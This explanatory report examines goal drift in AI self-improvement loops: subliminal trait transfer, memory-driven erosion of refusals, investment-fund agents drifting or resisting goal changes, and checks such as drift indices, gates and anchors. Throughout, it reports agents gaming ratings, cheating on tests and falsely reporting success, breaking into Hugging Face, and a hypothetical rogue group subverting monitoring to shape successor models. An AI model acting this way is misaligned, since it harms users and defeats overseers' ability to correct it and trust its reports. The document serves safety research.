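A model can also pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output seems unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a teacher model instructed to love cats continues sequences of random numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything but numbers. A student model without that instruction then trains on the remaining answers and becomes more likely to say cats when asked for its favourite animal.

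This is easier to understand if the teacher and the student began as the same model. For example, both might start with only two weights, u and v, set to 0. Each model's answer to number questions is u + v, and its fondness for cats is u. Raising the teacher's u to 1 makes it fond of cats, but also changes its answer to number questions from 0 to 1. The student then trains to give the answer 1 to number questions. Since u and v affect that answer equally, training raises both to 0.5, making the student half as fond of cats as the teacher. If the student's number answers depended on other weights, it would learn the numbers without becoming fonder of cats.

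Cloud and colleagues proposed that much the same thing happens in real models, which have billions of weights. When a student imitates any of the teacher's outputs, its weights move partly in the direction the teacher's had moved. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the result as a single internal direction that the student learns, which shifts its behaviour the way the teacher's instructions shifted the teacher's.

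Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The trait passed on best when this set was neither too small nor too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the instructions in the model's input. One student, trained with its model's standard instructions, named wolves in 50 percent of its answers when those instructions were present but in only 13 percent when they were missing. If a trait fades whenever the instructions change, goals would not pass reliably from one generation to the next in this way.

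However, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did pass a preference from teacher to student while training all the weights of a small model. They also varied what the teacher and student had in common. For each pairing, the table shows the share of students that had a stronger preference than every student in a control group, and how much stronger the preference typically was in those students.

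| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median gain in those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

So a shared origin isn't necessary, but it makes the effect far stronger. This matters because developers often train a new version of a model from the same base as the old one, using text that the old one wrote, which is close to the setup in the top row of the table. If they pretrain the new version from scratch, its starting weights and data are different, and the effect should be much weaker. All the models in these experiments were tiny by current standards, with around a billion weights or fewer.

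Filtering the data by content is a weak defence. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones that kept only the frequency of each number, and in one family of models this preserved 40 to 92 percent of the effect. Ordinary prose can also transmit a preference. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher that preferred dolphins faithfully reworded text about other subjects, and students trained on it became 19 percentage points more likely to prefer dolphins. The increase was still 18 points when the text explicitly contradicted the teacher's preference.

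Misaligned behaviour can spread from teacher to student in the same way as a harmless fondness for dolphins. According to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), the teacher determines the direction in which the student's behaviour changes, and the data determine how much it changes. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), which reports subliminal learning in seven new tasks, points out that the greatest threat is a trait nobody has thought to test for. A developer can check a teacher for political bias before using its output, but that check wouldn't reveal a trait no one had anticipated.

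### What agents save for later

An agent's behaviour can change a great deal while its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on a model with 480 billion weights, work through real software problems for three rounds and write down strategies that had helped. They then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4 percent of the requests without the strategies in its input and 54.4 percent with them. The share of requests that fully succeeded rose less, from 0.6 to 20.6 percent, so many of the agent's attempts to comply must have failed. The comparison was with an agent that had no notes, and any long stretch of coding advice might have had some of the same effect.

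An agent can also learn from its memory to pursue the wrong thing. In a simulation of 100 customer service conversations, an agent behaved well until about the sixtieth, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before the decline, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds lead to high ratings and began to act on that. Self-training had eroded safety gradually, which gives a developer some warning, but a developer who tested this agent after fifty conversations would have found nothing wrong.

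Leading models of 2025 were also prone to this. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which the agent's memory showed that a shortcut had worked before. Models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the shortcut, against the interests of the user or the company, in more than 60 percent of cases, but never did so without the memories. In one case, a medical agent whose reassuring answers had received good feedback suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot.

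Saved tools can be unsafe to reuse. Agents wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a similar task where security mattered more. For example, a tool for unpacking files may be safe with ordinary files but not with one prepared by an attacker. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in an average of 65.5 percent of the later tasks. This is carelessness rather than a change of goal, but the mistake recurs every time an agent uses the saved tool.

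The last experiment in the study changed the agent's working procedure. A search program spent 20 rounds looking for the procedure that scored best on coding problems, and settled on one that writes three answers and combines them. Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, though nothing about the procedure looks dangerous. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, and refusals are seldom detailed. As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the loop kept whatever raised the score, and the score did not measure safety. Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for most of these problems, but none fully restored safety.

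### Long tasks and inherited records

An agent can also drift within a single task, as the text it has to consider gets longer. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions gave it a goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both. News articles and emails from investors then pushed it towards the other goal, without ordering it to switch. If the agent normally put 80 percent of its budget into stocks that served its assigned goal but only 60 percent under this pressure, its drift score was 0.2.

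When the instructions only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Agents told to minimise emissions drifted less, scoring 0.25 to 0.37. Drift nearly vanished when agents were also told that this was their only goal and to ignore everything else.

Firm instructions were less effective when the agent first had to pursue profits as a means of reducing emissions later, and then return to its real goal. Most agents were worse at switching back the longer they had spent on profits. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but in the hardest version of the test it failed to sell many of the ones it already held. This is a small-scale form of an old worry that a system will come to treat a means, such as making money, as an end.

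Arike and colleagues tested several possible causes of drift. It was much weaker when they replaced the record of the profit phase with filler of the same length, so distance from the instructions didn't explain it. It also didn't grow with the length of the profit phase when they erased the record but left the stocks in place. But when they replaced the agents' past actions with meaningless text, some agents began to produce meaningless text. Models therefore seem to drift mainly because they imitate whatever pattern fills their input, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

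Newer agents resist the pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with hardly any drift. Menon and colleagues then had each model take over from an older one, GPT-4o mini, that had already drifted, and gave it the full record of that agent's actions. Some models, including Qwen3-235B, carried on in the wrong direction. Others usually recognised the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Across all the fund experiments, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

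Some of the apparent drift came from a misunderstanding. Agents often invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, and GPT-5 mini stopped keeping them once the instructions made clear that its budget included those stocks. The takeover test used one record of GPT-4o mini's drift, so another record might have given different results.

The same habit can make an agent hard to correct. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the instructions from profits to emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, as their own records showed them doing. The version of Claude that reasons before it acts was much better at switching. Sticking to the original goal was a failure here because the people in charge had changed it.

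The effect of the record was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where most of the newer agents recovered. The agent there had instructions to put insured patients first but was under pressure to put the sickest first. Many people would call that drift an improvement, but these tests measure how faithfully an agent follows its instructions, not how good its goals are. Menon and colleagues think the task was easier because it only involved sorting a queue, but the models' own values may also have affected the results.

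### Drift that levels off

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that small departures from a goal don't always lead to larger ones as a conversation goes on. At each turn, they compared the probabilities a model gave to possible next words with those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for staying on task. In conversations of about ten turns, where models played customers with a particular aim, the gap rose and fell within a limited range.

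They described the pattern with a simple equation. If D is the size of the gap at turn t, then on average:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b·Dₜ

If b is negative, gaps larger than −a/b tend to shrink and smaller ones tend to grow. For one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, this level was 20.4. Suppose b is −0.5, which makes a equal to 10.2. A gap that starts at 10 then grows to 15.2, 17.8 and 19.1 over the next three turns, approaching 20.4. Each turn halves the distance from that level, so the loop has a strength of 0.5. When the researchers reminded the model of its goal at two points in the conversation, the level fell to 17.6.

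The equation is weaker evidence than it looks, because random variation alone would make b negative. An unusually high reading tends to be followed by a more typical one. The fairly flat curves are more convincing, but they cover only a few turns, whereas Arike and colleagues found that drift increased as the profit phase grew from 2 to 64 steps. Much of the gap may also not be drift, since a small model differs from GPT-4.1 before the conversation starts. Finally, Dongre and colleagues were studying whether models lose track of information, which they distinguish from a change in values.

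Drift may level off far from where anyone wanted it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes debates among seven models on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation moved towards a stable region that depended more on the model than on the topic.

Drift levelled off in conversations but not in repeated self-distillation. One likely reason is that a model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, and its original instructions usually remain in its input. In the self-distillation loop, the teacher changed along with the student, so nothing kept either close to the starting point. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the teacher fixed, the rise in compliance disappeared.

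### Are these changes in goals?

A model can stop refusing harmful requests without acquiring a harmful goal. Answers to single questions can't show whether it pursues the same result across different situations. Phi-4's change is probably better described as the loss of a restraint. That could still be serious in a system that helps to train its successor, because it would be more willing to follow a bad instruction from a person or another agent.

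The customer service agent and the fund managers come closer to having goals, since they took many actions towards a result. But their goals came from notes and instructions, which a developer can delete. In an earlier version of the fund study, *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues say they did not test goals that a model acquires in training, which they consider a greater safety concern. Subliminal learning does change the weights and can pass on misaligned behaviour. It is therefore the most direct evidence that a lasting tendency could reach a successor unnoticed, although most of that evidence is about models' favourite animals.

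These results are also hard to extrapolate to the best current models. Newer agents are clearly better at keeping to their instructions, but larger Qwen3 models lost more of their refusals than smaller ones. The largest model in the self-distillation experiments had 32 billion weights, and the agents that Menon and colleagues tested came from 2025 or earlier. None of the experiments followed a goal through several full generations of models, with new pretraining, safety training and testing each time. Any of those steps could remove earlier drift or add more.

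## How could faster progress and goal drift feed each other?

A simple model can show what determines whether drift grows or fades over several full generations of AI systems. Let dₙ be the distance between a system's goals and the intended ones after n generations, in arbitrary units. Then:

dₙ₊₁ = (1 + a)(1 − c)·dₙ + e

The new error, e, is whatever goes wrong in training each generation. The amplification, a, is the extra departure from a system's influence on its successor, as when a biased model filters the next model's training text. The correction share, c, is the part of the existing departure that people and tests find and remove. This is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

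Suppose that e = 1, a = 0.2, and the goals are exactly right at the start. The departure then depends on c as follows:

| Share corrected (c) | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 3.6 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| 17% | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.9 | 14.5 | 46 |

If developers correct half of the departure each time, each generation inherits 60 percent of it (1.2 × 0.5), and the total levels off at 2.5. If they correct a tenth, each generation inherits 108 percent, and the departure keeps growing. The strength of this loop is (1 + a)(1 − c), where a is 0.2 in these examples and c is the share that developers correct. With that value of a, the strength exceeds 1 when c is below about 17 percent.

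The model assumes that all new errors point the same way. Ten errors of size 1 in one direction add up to 10, but in random directions they typically add up to only about 3. Real drift probably lies in between. A training process that rewards cheating in every generation will keep adding errors in the same direction, while other errors may partly cancel out.

### Less time for each correction

If each generation takes one month instead of six, those ten generations take ten months instead of five years. A company that needs a year to notice a change in its models' goals and decide what to do would have time to act within five years but not within ten months.

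Shorter generations could also lower c. If people find faults at a steady rate that catches half of them in six months, they catch only about 11 percent in one month. If nothing else changes, shortening generations from six months to one pushes the loop over the threshold.

But if a company merely splits six months of work into six smaller releases, each release should bring less new error and less amplification. If both shrink in proportion, the departure settles at about 2, so frequent releases are not harmful in themselves. They become dangerous when one month brings as much change as six months used to, because people have a sixth of the time to check it.

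Drift can also affect the pace of progress, depending on whether anyone notices it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and moved staff to security and alignment. Misbehaviour that people notice can therefore act as negative feedback. If nobody notices the drift, the company has no reason to slow down and may give the model more of the work on its successor. Progress would then stay fast, which would make drift harder to notice.

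### How acceleration could lower the share corrected

People are already doing less of the work of AI development. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where AI completed 1 percent of research and development with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

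Engineers who write less code themselves have more time to check what AI writes. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart. Of them, 82 percent reported spending less time writing code, and their attention had shifted towards directing, evaluating and correcting AI output. This might raise c if the amount of code stayed the same. But if output rises eightfold, as it did at Anthropic, and engineers double the time they spend checking, they spend only a quarter as much time on each line.

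People may also lose the skill they need to check AI's work. In a survey for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64 percent of practitioners named skill degradation as a problem, and the same share named reduced understanding of AI-generated code. One developer who had built a project with unfamiliar tools could verify what it did but not the underlying code. These answers reflect developers' concerns and don't measure how much skill they have lost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, quotes Anthropic's concern that junior engineers who rely on AI may not develop the skills to validate its code.

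Contest records measure skill more directly. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, except those who had qualified for elite contests. The leading AI companies presumably employ many such people, so they may lose less skill than the software industry as a whole. The study can't show that AI caused the slower improvement, and nobody has measured the skills of AI researchers in this way.

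Tests can also fall behind. Anthropic notes that Claude Mythos Preview was already near the upper limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Tests of a model's goals are also less reliable because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, say this already threatens the validity of some alignment audits. They interviewed 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. Much of today's oversight depends on features that future models may lack, such as reasoning in text that people can read. Taylor and colleagues forecast that oversight will weaken unless developers act, because newer methods aren't mature enough to replace the old ones. Chan and colleagues, citing OpenAI's documentation, report that recent models have already become harder to oversee.

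AI companies are partly filling the gap with AI reviewers. Claude now reviews proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are merged. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes, it found about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Engineers had missed those bugs, so AI review can raise c for ordinary software faults.

AI review may help less with drift, because a reviewer built on the same model can share the fault it is supposed to find. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, 1 percent of faults get past both. If they are copies of one model and miss the same faults, 10 percent get past both, and the second copy adds no protection.

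Giving a person the final say may not make much difference either. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, gives the example of a judge deciding on bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges defer to a fairly simple system in a familiar kind of case, researchers will find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI that argues that its more capable successor is safe.

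The Hugging Face incident shows that oversight of many agents can fail even when a company has warning signs and working monitoring tools. A team at OpenAI had seen signs in late May 2026, but the leaders who handled the first security response in July didn't know how significant those signs were. The company's monitors of model reasoning also weren't running on these tests. The agents did little to hide from people. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

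### Systems that shape their successors

So far, the amplification a has stood for accidental influence, but a misaligned system could also shape its successor on purpose. Chan and colleagues warn that such systems could "poison" the development of later ones. A system that does the training work might select biased data, weaken a test or redesign a grader. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that it might even pass on a trait through data that look harmless. It might fail to give its successor the goals it wanted, because aligning a successor is hard for an AI too, as Salib argued. Even then, the successor's goals wouldn't necessarily be closer to what people intended.

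In the model, deliberate influence raises a and also lowers c if the system hides what it has done. With a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the departure reaches about 55 after ten generations, compared with 14.5 before. But if developers still correct half of the departure, it levels off at 4 even with a = 0.5. Good correction can therefore limit the departure even when influence is strong, as long as the system can't interfere with the correction.

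Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) describes how that interference might build up. A group of agents sets up a hidden operation inside an AI company. It draws in newer and more capable models, tries to align them with the group, and compromises the company's security and monitoring. The newer models then do the same more skilfully, while the company keeps supplying computing power and hands over more of its work. Eventually, the group could control the development of all later systems.

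Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, wrote in August 2026 that agents would probably be able to start such an operation within six months. They might not try, and the later steps are conjecture. Some agents that came across the others' plans in July refused to join, so a rogue group can't count on recruiting every model it meets. A newer model would also need some reason to adopt the group's goals instead of its own, though the group might not need to persuade a model it had helped train.

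### Fewer small failures to learn from

Developers often discover a fault in a model that isn't yet capable enough to do much harm. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could remove this chance to catch faults early by making the jump in ability between releases much larger.

Suppose that models begin to cheat at ability level 10 and become able to hide it at level 20. If each release adds 3 levels, the models at levels 12, 15 and 18 will all cheat in ways people can catch. If each release adds 25 levels, the first model that cheats can also hide it. The developers would then have no earlier failures to study, even if they were just as careful.

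People have been poor at predicting AI safety failures. Conitzer points out that several new kinds have appeared in leading models over the last two years, and he isn't sure that anyone clearly anticipated them. Cotra regards the Hugging Face attack as a major warning but doubts that an equally clear one will come in time, because future agents could be better at hiding what they do.

A company could reduce this problem by testing intermediate versions that it never releases. That would give its own researchers more chances to find faults, but people outside the company would still see only the large jumps. The tests would also take time, and a company in a hurry might skip them.

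### Can the same speed-up serve safety research?

AI that speeds up research in general could also speed up AI safety research, as Chan and colleagues suggest. In the model, this would mean fewer new errors and a higher correction share. If a one-month generation brought as much change as a six-month one, people and AI together would have to find faults six times as fast to keep correcting half of the departure, but only about 1.6 times as fast to stop it from compounding. Both figures are plausible given the speed-ups that staff at AI companies already report.

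Anthropic's strongest evidence is an experiment from April 2026 on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. People would face a similar problem if they had to supervise AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 percent meant the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and defined the score.

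Much of alignment research has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which today's AI agents help to align the next generation and estimate how likely it is to be scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is low enough, the company puts the new generation to work, partly on assessing the generation after it.

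Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Researchers can easily measure whether a new training method raises a benchmark score, but they can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does. So they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments with weaker models, and judge how much it reveals about the powerful AI. People often make such judgements badly. If developers train agents on human approval, the agents learn to produce research that convinces people, and the errors that remain will mostly be ones people overlook.

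Agents can also make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, so reviewers don't expect them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that puts the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which reveals the purpose of the test to the model taking it.

In tests from spring 2026 that Bowkis and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of attempts. The testers could recognise a false report of success because they knew the tasks were impossible, but alignment researchers usually won't know in advance which conclusions are false.

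Even sound studies can lead to an overconfident conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose ten studies each suggest that the next system is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 20 percent chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong is still 20 percent. Agents with the same weights and training data are especially likely to share such assumptions, and they may produce so many studies that nobody can trace which ones depend on the same assumption.

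In other sciences, later experiments have often exposed bad judgements. Physicists, for instance, eventually gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether. Bowkis and colleagues don't think alignment research can rely on such corrections, because a company that wrongly believes a system is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

Mistakes in assessing an AI system are a serious problem if the system could cause a catastrophe, but most failures of present systems are visible and people can recover from them. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers may discover their mistakes about one generation in time to correct their assessment of the next. Such mistakes are therefore most worrying when progress is fast, which is also when companies would most need AI to do the safety research.

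Bowkis and colleagues discuss two main remedies. Developers could train agents on research tasks that people can grade and hope the skill carries over to tasks that people can't grade, or they could break a difficult judgement into easier ones. But nobody can confirm that the skill has carried over without some way to grade the harder tasks, and existing methods of breaking up judgements don't deal well with pieces of evidence that share hidden assumptions.

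Conitzer has a simpler objection to fully automating alignment research. If AI does all of it from some point on, building that AI is "the last bit of alignment work we do". People have to get that AI right, because they won't be able to correct it later. Conitzer thinks some automated alignment would be better than nothing if companies go ahead anyway, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

In the model, getting it right does not require perfection. If an AI reliably corrects half of any departure, even goals that start 10 units away will return to about 2.5. But the AI has to recognise the departure as a fault. If it has a mistaken idea of what people want, it will judge its successors by that idea and preserve the mistake, much like the realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' proof. Conitzer's objection is therefore stronger for errors in the AI's goals than for errors in its research.

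People could avoid handing over the last step by staying involved, but a fast loop might not leave them enough time, and they might not understand the choices. Conitzer compares the second problem to asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can express a preference about dinner or a walk, but it knows too little about the countries for its reaction to be useful, however much its owner wants to please it.

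### What people have observed

Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* finds empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but says that its effects on the pace of AI progress and the resulting risks are less well understood. Companies already use AI to do and review a growing share of AI research, and experiments show that models can pass on unwanted traits. But nobody has shown that faster progress lowers the share of drift that developers correct, or that drift then grows over several full generations. It is also still conjecture that a misaligned system would deliberately shape its successors, or that automated safety research would hide a catastrophic error.

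The correction share may be the easiest of these unknowns to study. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. The share they find would be a rough measure of c, and repeating the test with less time or more papers would show how quickly c falls. But the test might overestimate c. The errors that matter most survive training because people don't notice them, and an agent told to plant errors might not produce that kind.

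## Which technical checks can catch or limit drift?

A check on drift provides negative feedback, much as a sound engineer does by turning down the volume when a speaker starts to howl. The check has to measure the right thing and correct the drift before the loop produces the next system. In the model from the previous section, a good check raises c, the share of the existing departure that developers correct in each generation.

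### Measuring drift from the first version

In the essay on Schelling shifts, an agent loses most of its reluctance to hurt people because each version compares itself only with the one before. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitoring system that compares every version with the first. In the experiment, a model with 8 billion weights answers a question, software scores the answer, and the scores go into a prompt for a better answer. The cycle repeats up to 20 times. The weights never change, so the loop revises answers but doesn't train the model.

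The system calculates a Goal Drift Index from four differences between the first answer and the current one. The largest part, with a weight of 0.38, is the change in meaning, which the system estimates from the model's internal representations of the two answers. A weight of 0.29 goes to the change in the overall spread of recent answers, 0.21 to changes in layout, such as length and the use of lists, and 0.12 to changes in how often each word occurs. If these differences were 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, the index would be:

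0.38 × 0.2 + 0.29 × 0.5 + 0.21 × 0.6 + 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.38

Sahoo and colleagues set the weights and the alarm threshold by running three cycles on each of 18 tasks and having people label which answers had drifted. They chose the weights that best separated drifted answers from the rest, and a threshold of 0.44, which best balanced missed drift against false alarms.

The index measures goals only roughly. An answer with an unrelated meaning scores only about 0.5 on the first difference. Even if its vocabulary were also entirely new, these two differences would add just 0.31 to the index, and the alarm would depend on the other two. Deleting the word "not" from a piece of advice can reverse it while barely changing any of the four differences.

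A separate check tests each answer against explicit constraints, such as that code must run and contain no hard-coded results. Sahoo and colleagues call this check a constraint-preserving loss, although no training takes place. The system lists any violations in the next prompt and asks the model to fix them. If an answer satisfies none of the constraints, the system halts the loop.

The last safeguard estimates the risk that the next answer will be clearly worse than the best so far. It fits a straight line to the past quality scores, extends the line by one cycle and allows for the usual variation. Suppose the best score is 0.80, a drop of more than 0.05 counts as a regression, the line predicts 0.78, and scores typically vary by 0.04. The risk is then about 23 percent. The system's limit was 80 percent, so the loop would continue until the predicted score fell to about 0.72. This check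 protects the quality of the answers, but quality can stay high while goals change.

The main experiment used 63 tasks of each type:

| Type of task | Quality before | Quality after | Average drift index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| School maths | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

The truthfulness tasks improved least and drifted most, and in over half of the violations the model made something up. This fits the pattern in Chen and colleagues' survey, since a program can't easily check whether an answer is true. Drift rose early and mostly levelled off by the fifth cycle. Since the most efficient gains also came early, Sahoo and colleagues suggest stopping after five to seven cycles.

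These results don't show that the safeguards kept drift low, because there was no run without them for comparison. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer, 27.5 percent in one passage and 91.5 percent in another. It reports 3,780 cycles for 189 tasks, exactly 20 per task, so it's unclear whether the stopping rules ever ended a run early.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge two problems that a larger and cleaner experiment would still face. The index measures distance from the first model, so if that model has bad goals, the system will help preserve them. A model might also learn to evade the index. The choice of test questions also matters. A drift monitor that checked only maths answers could easily have missed the loss of refusals in the self-distillation experiments.

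### Gates and rollback

A monitor has an effect only if someone acts on its results. The simplest way to do this is with a gate, which rejects an update if the new version's safety score has fallen too far. Suppose a model refuses 99 percent of the harmful requests in a fixed test, and the gate rejects any update that lowers this by more than one percentage point. If twenty updates in a row each lower it by 0.8 points, all of them pass, and the model ends up refusing only 83 percent. A gate that compared each update with the original model would reject the second update, because the total loss would be 1.6 points.

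A stricter limit on each update helps only if the test is large. With 500 questions, the score of a model that truly refuses 99 percent of harmful requests will typically be off by about 0.4 percentage points by chance. A limit of 0.2 points would therefore reject many harmless updates and accept some harmful ones. With 10,000 questions, the typical error falls to 0.1 points.

A gate also becomes less informative the more often a loop uses it, because harmful updates can pass by chance. Suppose a harmful update has a 5 percent chance of passing. If the loop tries 50 variants of it, each with the same independent chance, the probability that at least one passes is 92 percent. This can happen without any system trying to cheat. Because the loop keeps whatever passes, it accumulates updates that were lucky or that changed behaviour only on the test questions.

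Developers can watch for this with a second test that isn't used to choose updates. If scores on the gate's test hold steady while scores on the second test fall, the gate no longer measures what it used to. A-Evolve-Training used its external score this way. But once developers start rejecting updates because of the second test, it becomes part of the gate too, and they need another separate test.

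A gate can also miss a fault the first time because nobody thought to test for it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that had not appeared in any test before release. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and later restored limited access. It found that improving the model's results on these tests also made the model safer in real use. This is encouraging because it means that a test based on real incidents can be a useful training target, at least for a while. OpenAI also began to monitor whole sequences of actions, since permissible steps can add up to an outcome that nobody would have permitted, like the twenty small losses in the example above.

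When a gate or monitor detects a fault late, developers can return to an earlier version. Sahoo and colleagues recommend saving a copy at every cycle for this purpose. Loading old weights is quick, but it doesn't undo the work the faulty version has already done. If that version filtered training data or wrote code for its successor, developers also have to find and recheck that data or code, which could take much longer than the update.

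A gate limits the speed of the loop because each update has to wait for its test. That test may be slow, since a fault that appears only after a week of continuous work takes about a week to find unless developers can reproduce it faster. If model generations become much shorter than the test, a company will have to choose between waiting for the test and releasing a model without it.

### Anchors outside the loop

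An anchor pulls every update towards something the loop can't change, whereas a gate only rejects bad updates. An anchor can be an earlier model with fixed weights, like the fixed teacher that prevented drift in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments. If the earlier model grades later ones, it still makes mistakes, but it can't acquire new ones from them. It also doesn't improve, so after several generations it may be unable to tell whether a much more capable model's work is sound, and the models will have had a long time to adapt to its blind spots.

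Human-written text is another anchor, and developers already keep it in the training mix to prevent model collapse. Pope suggests it may also keep the meaning of words stable, so that a model still understands an instruction as people do. In the earlier example of a biased filter, the share of favourable texts fell from 50 to 26 percent in ten rounds. If every model instead filtered the original human collection with the same bias, the share would stay at about 47 percent regardless of the number of rounds.

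Keeping a small amount of old data in training can be enough to preserve a model's abilities. Pope cites work at Meta in which a model kept almost all of its performance on earlier tasks when only 1 percent of the old data was retained. OpenAI found that training GPT-3 on human feedback made it worse at some language tasks, and that adding ordinary pretraining text largely prevented the loss. But these experiments measured skills rather than goals, and human text contains few examples of how an AI should behave while it designs its successor.

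The stored data can drift too. If a system chooses which old examples to keep, each choice limits the next, and a slight preference can grow from round to round. People or a fixed rule must therefore decide which examples stay, so that the anchor remains outside the loop.

Elastic weight consolidation, a DeepMind method that Pope also discusses, penalizes changes to weights that were important for an old task while a network trains on a new one. The network can then learn mostly with the weights that matter less. DeepMind used it to train networks on a series of handwritten-digit tasks and on a series of Atari games. Using it to preserve a model's goals would require knowing which weights those goals depend on, and in a large model those weights probably overlap with the ones that new training needs to change.

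Human review is the anchor that comes closest to what developers care about, but it's usually the slowest. Sahoo and colleagues recommend that people look at the records every 10 to 20 cycles. In the example with the gate, the model would have lost between 8 and 16 points by then. Because this schedule counts cycles, people also have to review more often as cycles get faster. Reviews would be at least ten weeks apart if a cycle takes a week, but less than a day apart if it takes an hour.

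### Can training make good values last?

These checks would be less necessary if a model's values survived further training on their own. Anthropic has had some success training values that hold in unfamiliar situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour then fell to about zero in a test that put them in fictional dilemmas themselves, even though giving advice is quite different from facing temptation. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic thinks Claude should act and why.

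Training on cases that closely resembled the test worked less well. It improved the test score, but the models did no better in separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought both methods worked, which is the same problem as with the overused gate. The result also suggests that models learn more general values from reasons and examples of good character than from practice at passing a particular test.

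Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic about alignment training overall. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that this training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which was about methods that worked in particular experiments. Together, the two findings suggest that developers can sometimes teach values that generalise but can't yet do so reliably.

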